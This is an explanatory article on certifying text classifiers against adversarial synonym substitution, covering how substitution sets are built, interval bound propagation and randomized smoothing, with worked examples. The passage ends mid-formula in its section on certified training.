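# Certified robustness of text classifiers to word substitution: the methods and evaluation protocol of Jia et al. (2019) and Cohen et al. (2019)

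## What a certificate for a text classifier says

A classifier has certified robustness at a particular input if there is a proof that it gives the same answer for every altered version of that input that an attacker is allowed to produce. For text, the attacker swaps words for others of similar meaning. Two 2019 papers shaped research on this problem. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained some of the first text models with such proofs, which cover every combination of a listed set of word swaps. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) used random sampling to obtain a different kind of guarantee for image classifiers, which later authors extended to text.

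### Scores, word vectors and swapped words

A text classifier assigns a text to one class from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Most current classifiers are neural networks. The network first replaces each word with a word vector, a list of numbers (300 of them in the pretrained vectors that Jia and colleagues started from). Words used in similar ways get similar vectors. The remaining layers combine the vectors into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. With only two classes, a single score is enough, and the prediction is positive if the score is above zero and negative if it is below.

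Near-synonyms have vectors that are close but not identical, so replacing a word with a near-synonym shifts the scores slightly. This usually doesn't change the prediction, but an attacker can choose replacements that push the scores towards the wrong class. One of Jia and colleagues' normally trained networks correctly classified a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but classified it as positive when "discovered" replaced "found". Other errors required more substitutions. In one review, the attack changed 15 words, turning "The creature looked very cheesy" into "The creature seemed supremely dorky". Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example, and they call the technique adversarial word substitution.

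Bigger models have the same weakness. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) attacked BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, on film reviews and reduced its accuracy from 91% to 20.1%.

### Why nobody can check every variant

A proof must state precisely what the attacker may do. For each position i of a text x, Jia and colleagues define a substitution set S(x, i), which contains the original word and its permitted replacements. The attack set consists of all texts formed by choosing one word from the substitution set at each position. It includes the original text, since the attacker may leave every word unchanged.

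The choices at different positions are independent, so the size of the attack set is the product of the sizes of the substitution sets. A text in which 103 words have one replacement each has 2^103 variants, or about 10^31. The median attack set for reviews in IMDB, the film-review dataset that Jia and colleagues used, is also about this size, and the largest has 10^271 members. A computer that checked a billion variants per second would need roughly 300 trillion years for the median review.

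Exhaustive checking is therefore practical only for texts with very few replaceable words. For other texts, one can either search part of the attack set for an error or reason about the whole set without listing it.

### Empirical and certified defences

Cohen et al. (2019) distinguish empirical defences from certified ones. An empirical defence makes a model harder to fool, and the evidence for it is that no known attack has broken it. The standard example is adversarial training, in which the developer searches for adversarial examples during training and adds them to the training data. Data augmentation is similar but takes less computation, because the developer adds randomly chosen variants without searching for ones that fool the model.

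When an attack on such a model fails, a better search may still succeed. Cohen and colleagues point to a series of defences for image classifiers that stronger attacks later broke. Jia and colleagues cite a text example in which Ebrahimi and colleagues trained models to withstand changes to individual characters. Compute limits restricted the training to a fast heuristic attack, and a search that used more compute at test time still fooled the models.

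A certified defence includes a procedure that tries to prove, for a given input, that the prediction is the same on the whole attack set. Such a proof is a certificate. It covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, and it holds even against attackers who know the network's architecture and all its parameters. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), calls these white-box attackers.

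A certificate applies to a single input, so a model can be certified on one review and not on the next. It covers only the substitutions in the attack set, so a synonym missing from the list, an added sentence or a paraphrase may still change the prediction. The certificate establishes that the prediction is constant across the attack set, but that prediction may be wrong.

### Four kinds of accuracy

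Researchers use four measures to summarise a model's behaviour over a test set. The table illustrates them with a convolutional neural network (CNN), a model that processes short runs of neighbouring words. Jia and colleagues trained this network on IMDB in the ordinary way.

| Measure | Share of test examples that the model classifies correctly... | Normally trained CNN on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | ...in their original form | 89% |
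| Attack accuracy | ...even after a particular attack has searched for an error | 7.9% |
| Robust accuracy | ...on every member of their attack set | unknown |
| Certified accuracy | ...with a certificate for the prediction | 0.1% |

Robust accuracy is the quantity of interest, and it is usually impossible to compute exactly, for the reason given above. The attack searches only part of the attack set and may miss errors, so attack accuracy is an upper bound on it. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because some examples may be robust without anyone having managed to prove it. For the same model, attack set and test examples, this gives:

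certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

The CNN's robust accuracy thus lies somewhere between 0.1% and 7.9%.

Papers do not always distinguish these terms. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, claim 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" for a CNN on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions sorted into ten topics. Their results table gives that number as accuracy under one attack, measured on 1,000 test examples that the model already classified correctly. The model's clean accuracy is 63.3%, so the result corresponds to about 57% of the full test set (0.907 × 0.633). A certified figure would be a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound if the attack's substitutions stay within the attack set. The 57% may not be even an upper bound, because the attack took its replacement words from a different resource than the one that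 defines the paper's attack set.

### "Not certified" does not mean "not robust"

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A positive margin means a correct prediction. The model is robust on an example exactly when the smallest margin in the attack set is positive, so Li and colleagues describe verification as a minimisation problem.

A method is complete if it always determines whether this minimum is positive, and so either proves robustness or establishes that an adversarial example exists. Li and colleagues note that this problem is NP-complete for neural networks, so the running time of every known algorithm can grow exponentially with the size of the network. When Cohen and colleagues surveyed complete methods in 2019, none had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes).

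Most certifiers compute a lower bound on the minimum margin instead of its exact value. If the bound is positive, the minimum margin is also positive, and the certificate is valid. If the bound is zero or negative, the example may or may not be robust. Such methods are sound, meaning they never certify a non-robust example, but incomplete, meaning they can fail to certify a robust one. Suppose the true minimum margin for a review is 0.4 and a certifier computes a lower bound of −0.2. No attack within the attack set can succeed, yet the review gets no certificate. A second certifier with a tighter bound, say 0.1, would certify the same model on the same review. A missing certificate may therefore reflect a weakness of the model or of the proof technique.

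Newer models have the same problem. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes frequent false alarms in verifying transformers, the architecture behind BERT and today's large language models. The certifier has to approximate each non-linear operation in the network, and the approximation errors accumulate, so the final bounds appear to violate a property that the network in fact satisfies.

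The resulting uncertainty can be wide. Another of Jia and colleagues' CNNs, trained with data augmentation, had an attack accuracy of 35.2% on IMDB and a certified accuracy of 0.3%. For about a third of the test reviews, then, the attack found no error, but the certifier could not prove that none existed. Jia and colleagues leave open whether a stronger attack might have found more errors or the bounds might be loose.

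### Two routes to a certificate

Jia and colleagues' certifier is deterministic. It uses interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds on every activation, layer by layer, until it has bounds on the output. The attack set is fixed in advance, and a certificate for a review means that all of the review's variants in that set, 10^31 of them or more, get the same label.

Cohen and colleagues build a second classifier around a trained model, the base classifier, without changing it. This smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier predicts most often across copies of the input with random Gaussian noise added. Its certificate has a certified radius, which is the size of the largest change the guarantee covers, in a stated measure of distance. It also has a failure probability, alpha, which is the largest chance that sampling error makes the procedure issue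 a false certificate. Cohen and colleagues mostly set alpha to 0.001.

The one-in-a-thousand probability applies to the random samples drawn during certification, not to the share of attacks that succeed. If those samples were representative, no attack within the radius can change the smoothed classifier's prediction, but if they were badly unrepresentative, the certificate may be false. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't hold if the base classifier is deployed instead.

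Cohen and colleagues tested their method only on images. It adds Gaussian noise to pixel values, but words are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts, so methods for text needed other kinds of randomness. Ye and colleagues substituted words at random and used Jia and colleagues' method as one of their baselines. *CERT-ED* (2024) adapted a random deletion scheme, and its certificate covers added and deleted words as well as substituted ones. *CluCERT* (2025) applied smoothing with word substitutions to large language models. Papers on text that credit Cohen and colleagues borrow their method and their way of reporting results, but the original paper contains no evidence about how well either works on language.

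### The steps of an evaluation

Whichever route the researchers take, the work has six steps, and decisions at each of them affect the final figure.

1. Choose the substitutions. This fixes the attack set. The researchers also decide whether the attacker may change every word or has a word budget, a maximum number of words to change.
2. Choose a certifier. Interval bounds require a formula for every operation inside the network, whereas random sampling needs only the model's answers.
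3. Train the model to suit the certifier. The 0.1% in the table above is what interval bounds gave for a CNN without such training.
4. Certify each test example, and record whether the prediction is correct and whether it has a certificate.
5. Attack the same examples within the same attack set, to get the upper bound.
6. Report clean, attack and certified accuracy together with the substitution sets and the number of test examples, and for a sampling method also the failure probability.

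The choice of dataset matters too, partly because long texts give the attacker more words to change. Five English datasets come up repeatedly:

- IMDB, which Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page offers for download, has 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, each positive or negative. Some run to hundreds of words.
- SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference) consists of sentence pairs. The model decides whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither, and in Jia and colleagues' tests the attacker may change only the second.
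- Amazon reviews exist in two versions, which Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built from one collection: a five-class task of predicting the star rating and a two-class task of telling positive from negative. Their lowest error rates were about 40% on the first and 5% on the second, so an "Amazon" accuracy means little until one knows the version.
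- AG News, also from Zhang and colleagues, has 120,000 training and 7,600 test items, each made up of a news article's title and description. Its four classes, as *A Multilingual Encoding Method for Text Classification and Dialect Identification* (2019) gives them, are Sports, Sci/Tech, Business and World.
- SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, contains single sentences from film reviews, positive or negative, and so gives the attacker far fewer words to work with than IMDB.

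## Deciding which word substitutions the guarantee covers

A certificate's usefulness depends on which replacements the researchers permit for each word, because these define the attack set. Listing replacements by hand for tens of thousands of words would take too long, so researchers generate the lists automatically. Jia and colleagues adapted the lists from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), which presented an attack rather than a defence.

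### Neighbours in an adjusted vector space

The attack of Alzantot and colleagues repeatedly picks a word in the text and looks for a replacement in three steps:

1. Find the eight words whose vectors lie closest to the vector of the chosen word, and discard any that are more than 0.5 away.
2. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence, score the result with a language model (a program that estimates how probable a piece of text is), and keep the four best.
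3. Choose the candidate that most raises the score of the class the attacker wants.

Steps 1 and 2 determine which replacements are allowed. Step 3 is part of the genetic search for an error. The attack skips common articles and prepositions, and it may change at most 20% of the words in an IMDB review and 25% in an SNLI example.

Step 1 would work badly with ordinary word vectors. Opposites often occur in the same contexts, so they too get similar vectors. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha et al., 2016) shows that the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of pretrained vectors, include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". An attacker using such a list could reverse the meaning of a sentence, in which case a good classifier should change its answer.

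Mrkšić and colleagues propose a remedy, counter-fitting, which adjusts existing vectors to minimise the sum of three penalties. In their method, the distance d between two vectors is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so d is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles.

- Each pair of known antonyms adds max(0, 1 − d), which pushes the two words apart until they are at right angles.
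- Each pair of known synonyms adds d, which pulls the two words together.
- Each pair of words that were close in the original space adds max(0, d_new − d_old), which discourages the procedure from separating them and so preserves what the vectors already encoded.

Counter-fitting used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs from WordNet, a dictionary database compiled by people, and PPDB, a database of paraphrases. After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The antonyms are gone, but "afford" isn't a synonym. The neighbours of "British" now include "London" and "BBC". Counter-fitting seems better at removing antonyms than at ensuring that the remaining neighbours are synonyms.

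Jia and colleagues use the counter-fitted vectors only to define the substitution sets. Their classifiers read the text through a different set of vectors.

### Three changes to make the sets certifiable

The original attack checks each candidate replacement against the current, already altered text, so the permitted replacements change as the attack runs. The version in *TextAttack* (2020), a software framework that reimplements published attacks, is also set to use the current text for both the distance check and the language-model check. Changing one word can therefore permit or forbid a change to another. The original attack can also change the same word several times, moving it a little further from its first meaning each time, which Jia and colleagues call semantic drift.

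The attack set must be fixed before certification starts, so Jia and colleagues compute every substitution set once, from the original text, and allow at most one replacement at each position. This makes the choices at different positions independent and avoids recalculating language-model scores at every step of the search. However, the filter evaluates each substitute with the original words around it. Two substitutes that each fit the original sentence may not fit together, and the procedure does not check the combination.

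The second change concerns the language model. The one in the original attack was slow, which limited its context to one word on either side of the substitute. Jia and colleagues chose a faster model and gave it six words on either side. A neighbour of the original word belongs to S(x, i) if

log P(window with the substitute) ≥ log P(original window) − 5.

If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, the filter removes a substitute only when it makes the 13-word window more than about 148 times less probable (e^5 ≈ 148). The filter that Alzantot and colleagues describe ranks the candidates and keeps the best four, however poor they are, whereas a threshold can keep all eight or none. Jia and colleagues describe that older filter as a threshold too, which doesn't match the original paper.

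Finally, Jia and colleagues apply the language-model filter only at test time. During training, the model is trained to withstand all the neighbours of each word, including those the filter would reject, so that it becomes robust to a larger space of changes and doesn't specialise to one language model. But the certified accuracies they report are for the smaller, filtered sets.

These settings can greatly change the size of the attack set, as a made-up example shows. In "This dull film wastes a talented cast", suppose that "this" and "a" have no replacements and that each of the other five words has eight. Counting the original word, each of those five positions has nine options, so the attack set contains 9^5 = 59,049 sentences. If the language model rejects half of the replacements at each position, 5^5 = 3,125 sentences remain. If all the replacements are kept but the attacker may change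 at most three words, the set contains 5,801 sentences.

### Words that nobody may change

The counter-fitted vocabulary that Jia and colleagues use has 50,000 words. A word outside it has no neighbours, so its substitution set contains only the word itself. This creates a loophole, because a model can be certified as robust by relying on such words. Suppose an unusual surname is missing from the vocabulary and appears mostly in positive reviews. A model that classified reviews only by whether they contained the surname would be provably robust to every permitted substitution, even though its predictions would not depend on the rest of the review.

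Training for certificates strongly encourages this kind of shortcut. Jia and colleagues accept it as a valid way to get high certified accuracy, but not as a valid robustness strategy in general, so on IMDB they delete every word outside the vocabulary before the text reaches the network.

The deletion closes only part of the loophole. Jia et al. report that 24,389 of the 50,000 words inside the vocabulary also have no neighbours, and those words stay in the text. A model can still gain certificates by relying on them. How much this matters depends on how often such words occur in reviews and how much they reveal about the verdict, neither of which the vocabulary count measures.

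Following the original attack, Jia and colleagues allow changes only to the second sentence of an SNLI pair (the hypothesis), so an SNLI certificate does not cover changes to the first sentence (the premise). They note that one could allow changes to the premise as well. Hypotheses average nine words, compared with 229 for IMDB reviews, according to Alzantot and colleagues.

### Why linked synonyms cannot share one vector

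A seemingly simpler way to get a guarantee is to give the network the same vector for a word and all its permitted replacements. No substitution could then affect the network's output, so there would be no need to compute bounds.

But the lists overlap. Neighbours must share a vector, so if A is a neighbour of B and B is a neighbour of C, all three words get the same vector, even if A and C mean different things. Following every such link produces classes of connected words.

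When Jia and colleagues did this, 19,122 of the 50,000 words fell into a single class, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A sentiment classifier that can't distinguish these words has lost much of the information it needs. As in semantic drift, many small, acceptable steps add up to a large change in meaning. A certifier avoids the problem because it allows only one step from the original word at each position. "Good" and "bad" can keep different vectors, and the certifier has to show that the replacements for the words in the text don't change the prediction.

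### Other ways to draw up the lists

At about the same time, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, certified text models with much smaller attack sets. They took synonym pairs directly from PPDB and filtered them by part of speech to prevent substitutions such as a noun for a verb. They trained their models against up to three changed words and tested them against limits from one to six. On the single sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the largest attack set had 49 members with one changed word, 674 with two and 5,136 with three. A computer can check sets of that size exhaustively.

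Ye and colleagues went back to counter-fitted GloVe vectors, with a further processing step, but replaced the fixed number of neighbours with a similarity threshold. Two words count as synonyms if the cosine of the angle between their vectors is at least 0.8. A word can thus have many synonyms or none. The relation is also symmetric, which isn't true of nearest-neighbour lists: B may be among the eight words closest to A while A is not among the eight closest to B. In their main experiments the attacker may change every word. (Ye and colleagues draw their random samples from different, larger sets, which don't define what the attacker may do.)

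| Source | Where the replacements come from | Check against the context | Words the attacker may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | 8 nearest counter-fitted neighbours, within distance 0.5 | best 4 according to a language model | 20% on IMDB, 25% on SNLI |
| Jia and colleagues | nearest counter-fitted neighbours, as above | log-probability may fall by at most 5 (test time only) | any number |
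| Huang and colleagues | PPDB synonyms | part of speech | 3 in training, 1 to 6 in tests |
| Ye and colleagues | all words with cosine similarity of at least 0.8 | none described | any number |

Two certified accuracies on the same dataset can therefore refer to quite different attackers. Some papers on transformers use no word list. Liu and colleagues, for example, let the vector of a single word move anywhere within a distance epsilon of its original position, and look for the largest epsilon they can certify. Most points in that region don't correspond to any word. To find out which synonyms such a certificate covers, one has to check which word vectors lie inside the region.

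### Are the substitutes really synonyms?

Jia and colleagues justify their starting point by citing the human evaluation in Alzantot and colleagues' paper. Twenty volunteers labelled 100 altered film reviews as positive or negative, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. The volunteers also compared altered reviews with the originals on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), giving an average rating of 2.23. Alzantot and colleagues interpret this as a small perceived difference, although it is not far below the scale's midpoint of 2.5. They do not report how often volunteers' answers matched the labels of unaltered reviews, so it is hard to tell how many of the mismatches the substitutions caused.

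The study also tested a weaker attacker than the one Jia and colleagues define, because it capped changes at 20% of the words. Successful attacks on film reviews changed 14.7% on average. Jia and colleagues removed the cap, and in one short review in their appendix, the attack changed 16 of about 60 words, or 27%. It turned "I can't wait till this comes out on DVD" into "I couldn't wait unless this comes out on DVD". They also describe no exemption for prepositions, and another sample replaces "over" with "finished" in a sentence recommending one film over another.

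The appendix to Jia et al. (2019) contains many substitutes that passed the language-model filter but that few people would accept as synonyms. "The worst excuse for a motion picture" became "the toughest excuse for a motion picture", a "really bad" list of Christmas films became a "really wicked" one, and a film "shot on a small budget" became one "murdered on a tiny budget". Jia and colleagues chose these samples at random from reviews on which the attack had succeeded, so they don't represent the substitution sets as a whole.

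The classifier's task requires only that a substitution leave the correct label unchanged. "Murdered on a tiny budget" is nonsense, but it is still clear from the rest of the review that the writer liked the film. "Wicked" is a harder case because it can be praise in informal English.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured the problem more systematically. They took AG News items that an existing attack, TextFooler, had altered. For each word the attack had replaced, they retrieved the 30 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted GloVe vectors and sorted them with the help of WordNet:

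| Type of neighbour | Average number out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Synonym in the sense the sentence requires | 0.22 |
| Synonym in some other sense | 1.01 |
| Antonym | 0 |
| Other form of the same word | 1.55 |
| None of these | 27.22 |

The distinction between senses matters because each word has only one vector, whatever its meaning in a sentence. Chiang and Lee give the example of "I highly recommend it" in a film review, where "commend" preserves the meaning but "urge" doesn't, because it is a synonym of "recommend" only in the sense of pushing for something. A thesaurus doesn't solve this by itself. In an attack that takes its replacements from WordNet, they found that only 20.2% of the 26,600 substitutions matched the sense of the original word, while 75.4% belonged to a different sense.

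A stricter similarity threshold doesn't help much either. Chiang and Lee tested how well vector similarity separates right-sense synonyms from other kinds of word, using a score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Similarity scored 0.980 against antonyms, so counter-fitting achieves its main purpose, but only 0.627 against synonyms in the wrong sense. It scored 0.433 against other forms of the same word, so raising the threshold tends to keep forms like "recommends" and discard synonyms like "commend". This is a concern for Ye and colleagues' sets, which rely on a similarity threshold.

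Jia and colleagues' sets contain at most eight neighbours, not 30, so these numbers don't transfer directly. But the eight nearest neighbours are among the 30 nearest, so for the words Chiang and Lee examined, a list of eight contains on average at most 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and at most 1.23 in any sense. The distance limit and the language model would remove some bad candidates but can't add good ones.

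A stronger objection to how Chiang and Lee count synonyms is that they treat WordNet as the standard. Nobody rated the large "none of these" group, which may include words that a reader would accept in context. They argue that a valid substitute must at least be a WordNet synonym. That seems too strict for sentiment analysis, where a word can be a poor synonym and still leave a review's sentiment unchanged.

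Chiang and Lee also didn't test a language-model filter like Jia et al.'s. The automatic checks they did test performed poorly. A sentence-similarity model gave scores of roughly 0.80 or more even after up to ten words had been replaced with random common words, while attacks often set the passing score at around 0.85 or lower. A grammar checker reported an average of 0.97 errors in sentences where Chiang and Lee had deliberately corrupted an average of 4.37 verbs.

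### What an overlarge set does to a guarantee

Invalid substitutes are a more serious problem for attacks than for certificates. An attack that succeeds only by replacing "bad" with "wicked" hasn't shown that the model fails on real synonyms. A certificate covers every text in the attack set, so if the list includes the real synonyms, the certificate holds for them no matter what else the list contains. Huang and colleagues use the same reasoning when they verify a model on a larger but more convenient region than the one they care about.

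Certified accuracy on a large attack set is also a valid lower bound on robust accuracy for any smaller set inside it, but attack accuracy on the large set isn't necessarily an upper bound for the smaller one, because the successful attacks may all have used words that the smaller set excludes. The 7.9% attack accuracy of Jia et al.'s normally trained CNN may therefore overstate how vulnerable the model is to genuine synonyms, but their certificates remain valid even if some of the substitutes aren't synonyms.

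This defence doesn't extend to synonyms missing from the list, and automatically generated sets can include many unsuitable words and still miss suitable ones.

Unsuitable words also make certificates harder to obtain. The certifier has to rule out an error on every variant, even the nonsensical ones, so a single bad substitute can prevent a review from being certified. Training against a large set can also lower clean accuracy, because the model learns to ignore sometimes informative differences between words. Huang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Training for certificates against synonym swaps reduced clean accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank from 84.8% to 81.7%. Training against typing errors, where the largest attack set was about 280 times bigger, reduced it from 79.8% to 74.2%. The comparison is only suggestive, since one model takes words as input and the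 other takes characters.

The worst substitutions are those that change the correct label. Suppose a review is "a bad film", and the substitution set for "bad" includes "wicked". Some readers would take "a wicked film" as a recommendation. A certificate for the original review guarantees that the model labels both versions negative, which those readers would consider wrong for "a wicked film".

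## Certifying with interval bounds, and training for them

The substitution sets can generate 10^31 texts or more, so a certifier has to prove robustness without listing them. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the deterministic method, replaces each value the network computes with a range that holds for the whole attack set. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, turned this idea into a practical way to train image classifiers. Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues each adapted it to text in 2019.

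### A box around each word

Write v(w)_j for coordinate j of the vector of word w. For each position i of the text, Jia and colleagues take the smallest and the largest value of every coordinate over the substitution set:

l_ij = min of v(w)_j over all w in S(x, i)

u_ij = max of v(w)_j over all w in S(x, i)

These limits define the smallest axis-aligned box that contains all the vectors in the set. This step takes little computation because it treats each position separately. A 229-word review with nine options at every position has 9^229 variants, but the certifier looks up only 9 × 229 = 2,061 vectors.

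The drawback is that the box also contains vectors that belong to no word. Image classifiers don't have this problem at the input, because the attacker may usually shift each pixel by up to a fixed amount, which makes the set of permitted images a box.

A made-up text of two words shows the consequences. Each word vector has only two coordinates, h1 and h2.

| | Original word | Substitutes | Range of h1 | Range of h2 |
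|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word one | (2.0, 0.9) | (1.2, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.4) | 0.8 to 2.0 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Word two | (0, −0.1) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0 to 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.1 |

The network computes h1 − 1.5 h2 for each word, averages the two results and adds 0.2. The original text scores 0.6, so the prediction is positive.

The attack set contains only six texts, so we can check them all. The three options for word one give 0.65, 0.75 and 0.2, and the two options for word two give 0.15 and 0.05. The lowest score is therefore (0.2 + 0.05)/2 + 0.2 = 0.325. This is positive, so the model is robust on this text, though IBP may not be able to prove it.

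### Affine layers

An affine layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and adds a constant: z = a · h + b. Convolutions and averages are also affine. To find the smallest possible z, take the lower limit of every input with a positive weight and the upper limit of every input with a negative weight. For the largest z, do the reverse. Gowal and colleagues compute both at once from the centre and the radius (half the width) of each input interval:

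centre of z = a · (l + u)/2 + b

radius of z = |a| · (u − l)/2

Here |a| is the list of absolute values of the weights. The new interval runs from the centre minus the radius to the centre plus the radius. This form needs two matrix multiplications instead of four.

In the example, the weights are 1 and −1.5. The box for word one has its centre at (1.4, 0.6) and radii of 0.6 and 0.3, so the output has centre 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5 and radius 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05. Its interval is −0.55 to 1.55. For word two, the same calculation gives −0.15 to 0.35. Averaging the two intervals and adding 0.2 gives a score between −0.15 and 1.15.

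The lower limit is negative, so the text gets no certificate, although the model is robust on it. The lower limit for word one came from the corner (0.8, 0.9), which combines the h1 of one substitute with the h2 of the original word, a pair of values that no single word has.

### Activation functions, products and softmax

Between affine layers, networks apply activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh are monotonic: their output never falls when their input rises. The rule is therefore to apply the function to both limits:

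new interval = [f(l), f(u)]

ReLU would turn the interval from −0.55 to 1.55 into one from 0 to 1.55.

Affine and monotonic rules are enough for a CNN. Jia and colleagues added rules for two further operations so that they could certify other kinds of text model. One is the product of two activations, which occurs in LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, which read a text word by word and update a running state). If the two factors lie in [l1, u1] and [l2, u2], the extreme products occur at the corners:

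lower limit = min(l1·l2, l1·u2, u1·l2, u1·u2)

upper limit = max(l1·l2, l1·u2, u1·l2, u1·u2)

If one factor lies in [−1, 2] and the other in [3, 4], the products of their endpoints are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result lies between −4 and 8. Attention, which sets how much weight each word gets, uses dot products. A dot product is a sum of such products, so the certifier bounds each one, then adds the lower bounds together and the upper bounds together. The affine rule would not work because both factors vary, whereas the weights in an affine layer are constant.

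The other operation is softmax, which attention uses to convert a list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1. The share of item c is exp(z_c) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all items j. It is largest when z_c is as high as possible and all the other inputs are as low as possible:

upper limit = exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + sum of exp(l_j) over all j other than c)

Swapping l and u gives the lower limit. Suppose attention divides its weight between two words whose inputs both lie between 0 and 1. Each share then lies between 0.27 and 0.73. These limits are correct for each share, but the interval calculation for the next layer ignores the relationship between the shares. It therefore allows both to be 0.73 at once, even though they must sum to 1. This looseness is one reason researchers later developed tighter bounds for attention networks.

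The same thing happens in simpler layers. If two activations are always equal and both lie between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic puts it between −1 and 1. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains that intervals ignore the dependencies between a layer's inputs, and that the resulting overestimates grow as they pass through further layers.

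IBP is sound despite this slack, because each rule gives an interval that contains every value the operation can produce from inputs within the incoming limits. The final interval therefore contains the score of every text in the attack set.

### The test on the scores

With a single score, a positive prediction gets a certificate if the lower limit is above zero, and a negative prediction gets one if the upper limit is below zero. With several classes, the lower limit of the correct class's score must exceed the upper limit of every other class's score.

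Gowal and colleagues tightened the test for several classes by bounding the difference between two scores directly, instead of bounding each score separately. This is possible because the last layer is affine, so the difference is also an affine function of the preceding activations. Suppose the last layer computes two scores from one activation h between 0 and 2, with h for the correct class and h − 1 for the other. The first score lies between 0 and 2 and the second between −1 and 1, so the simple test fails because the correct class's lower bound, 0, is less than the other class's upper bound, 1. But the correct class is always ahead by exactly 1, and bounding the difference directly shows this. In their image experiments, this method gave a small but consistent improvement.

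The procedure takes about as much computation as running the network twice, no matter how many variants the text has. Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 IMDB reviews in five seconds.

### Taking the box one step later

IBP failed on the two-word text because it bounded h1 and h2 separately before combining them. Suppose the certifier keeps the same network but first computes h1 − 1.5 h2 for every permitted word, then takes the smallest and largest values. Word one now ranges from 0.2 to 0.75 and word two from 0.05 to 0.15. The lower limit on the score is (0.2 + 0.05)/2 + 0.2 = 0.325, which equals the true minimum, so the text is certified.

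Jia and colleagues build this step into their models. Each pretrained GloVe vector p(w) passes through an additional layer before the network combines any words:

v(w) = ReLU(g(p(w)))

Here g is a linear transformation learned during training. The certifier computes its boxes around the vectors v(w), not the original p(w).

The example is unusually favourable because it reduces each word to one number, and an interval around single numbers has no empty corners. Jia and colleagues' layer outputs many numbers per word, so some corners remain empty, but training can adjust g so that the vectors of near-synonyms fill their boxes better. The certifier can't delay forming the box much beyond this layer, because when a layer combines three neighbouring words with nine options each, there are 9^3 = 729 combinations per window, and many more in later layers that combine more words.

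The additional layer was essential. When Jia and colleagues trained a CNN directly on the pretrained vectors, or took the boxes before the layer instead of after it, certified accuracy on development data (examples set aside for tuning) never exceeded 52.2%. IMDB has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so a model that labeled every review positive would have a certified accuracy of about 50%. With the layer in place and the boxes taken after it, the CNN reached 72.5% on 1,000 development reviews.

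For each word with neighbours, Jia and colleagues also computed the average width of its box, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation over the whole vocabulary. Without that division, shrinking every vector would make all the boxes look smaller. The CNN's layer had narrower boxes than the GloVe vectors for 78.2% of words after training for certificates, compared with 54.5% after ordinary training.

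Other experiments also suggest that the choice of word vectors affects certification. When Huang and colleagues replaced their models' GloVe input vectors with counter-fitted ones, the number of examples that IBP could verify rose by up to 33.2%. The largest gain was for an ordinarily trained model and an attacker who could change one word. Clean accuracy fell slightly.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained the word vectors to have small boxes. For each word, they took the largest distance to any of its synonyms in each coordinate and trained the vectors to reduce the sum of these distances. This alone would pull whole chains of linked synonyms together, including "good" and "bad", so they also pushed each word away from randomly drawn words until the distance reached a set limit. Clean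 accuracy dropped sharply when they set that limit too low.

Combined with IBP training, these vectors raised certified accuracy on IMDB from 76.73% to 84.78%. The lower figure isn't a weak baseline, since it comes from Wang and colleagues' own carefully tuned IBP training on a slightly larger CNN. The way the box was measured made a large difference, and certified accuracy was 60.60% when training reduced only the widest coordinate instead of the sum over all coordinates. One epoch (a single pass through the training data) of ordinary training on top of the new vectors gave 72.37%, but further ordinary training lowered it. Good vectors therefore seem to provide much of the certified accuracy, though the later layers can undo this gain.

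### Training on the bound

Ordinary training minimises a loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct class a lower probability. This loss doesn't penalise wide intervals, so IBP can prove almost nothing about the trained model, as in the 0.1% result for Jia and colleagues' ordinary CNN.

Certified training adds the bound itself to the loss. For each training text, the certifier computes worst-case scores, with the correct class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. The loss for these scores, U, is at least as large as the loss on any text in the attack set. With L for the ordinary loss on the original text, Jia and colleagues minimise the sum over all training examples of

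(1 − κ) · L + κ · U

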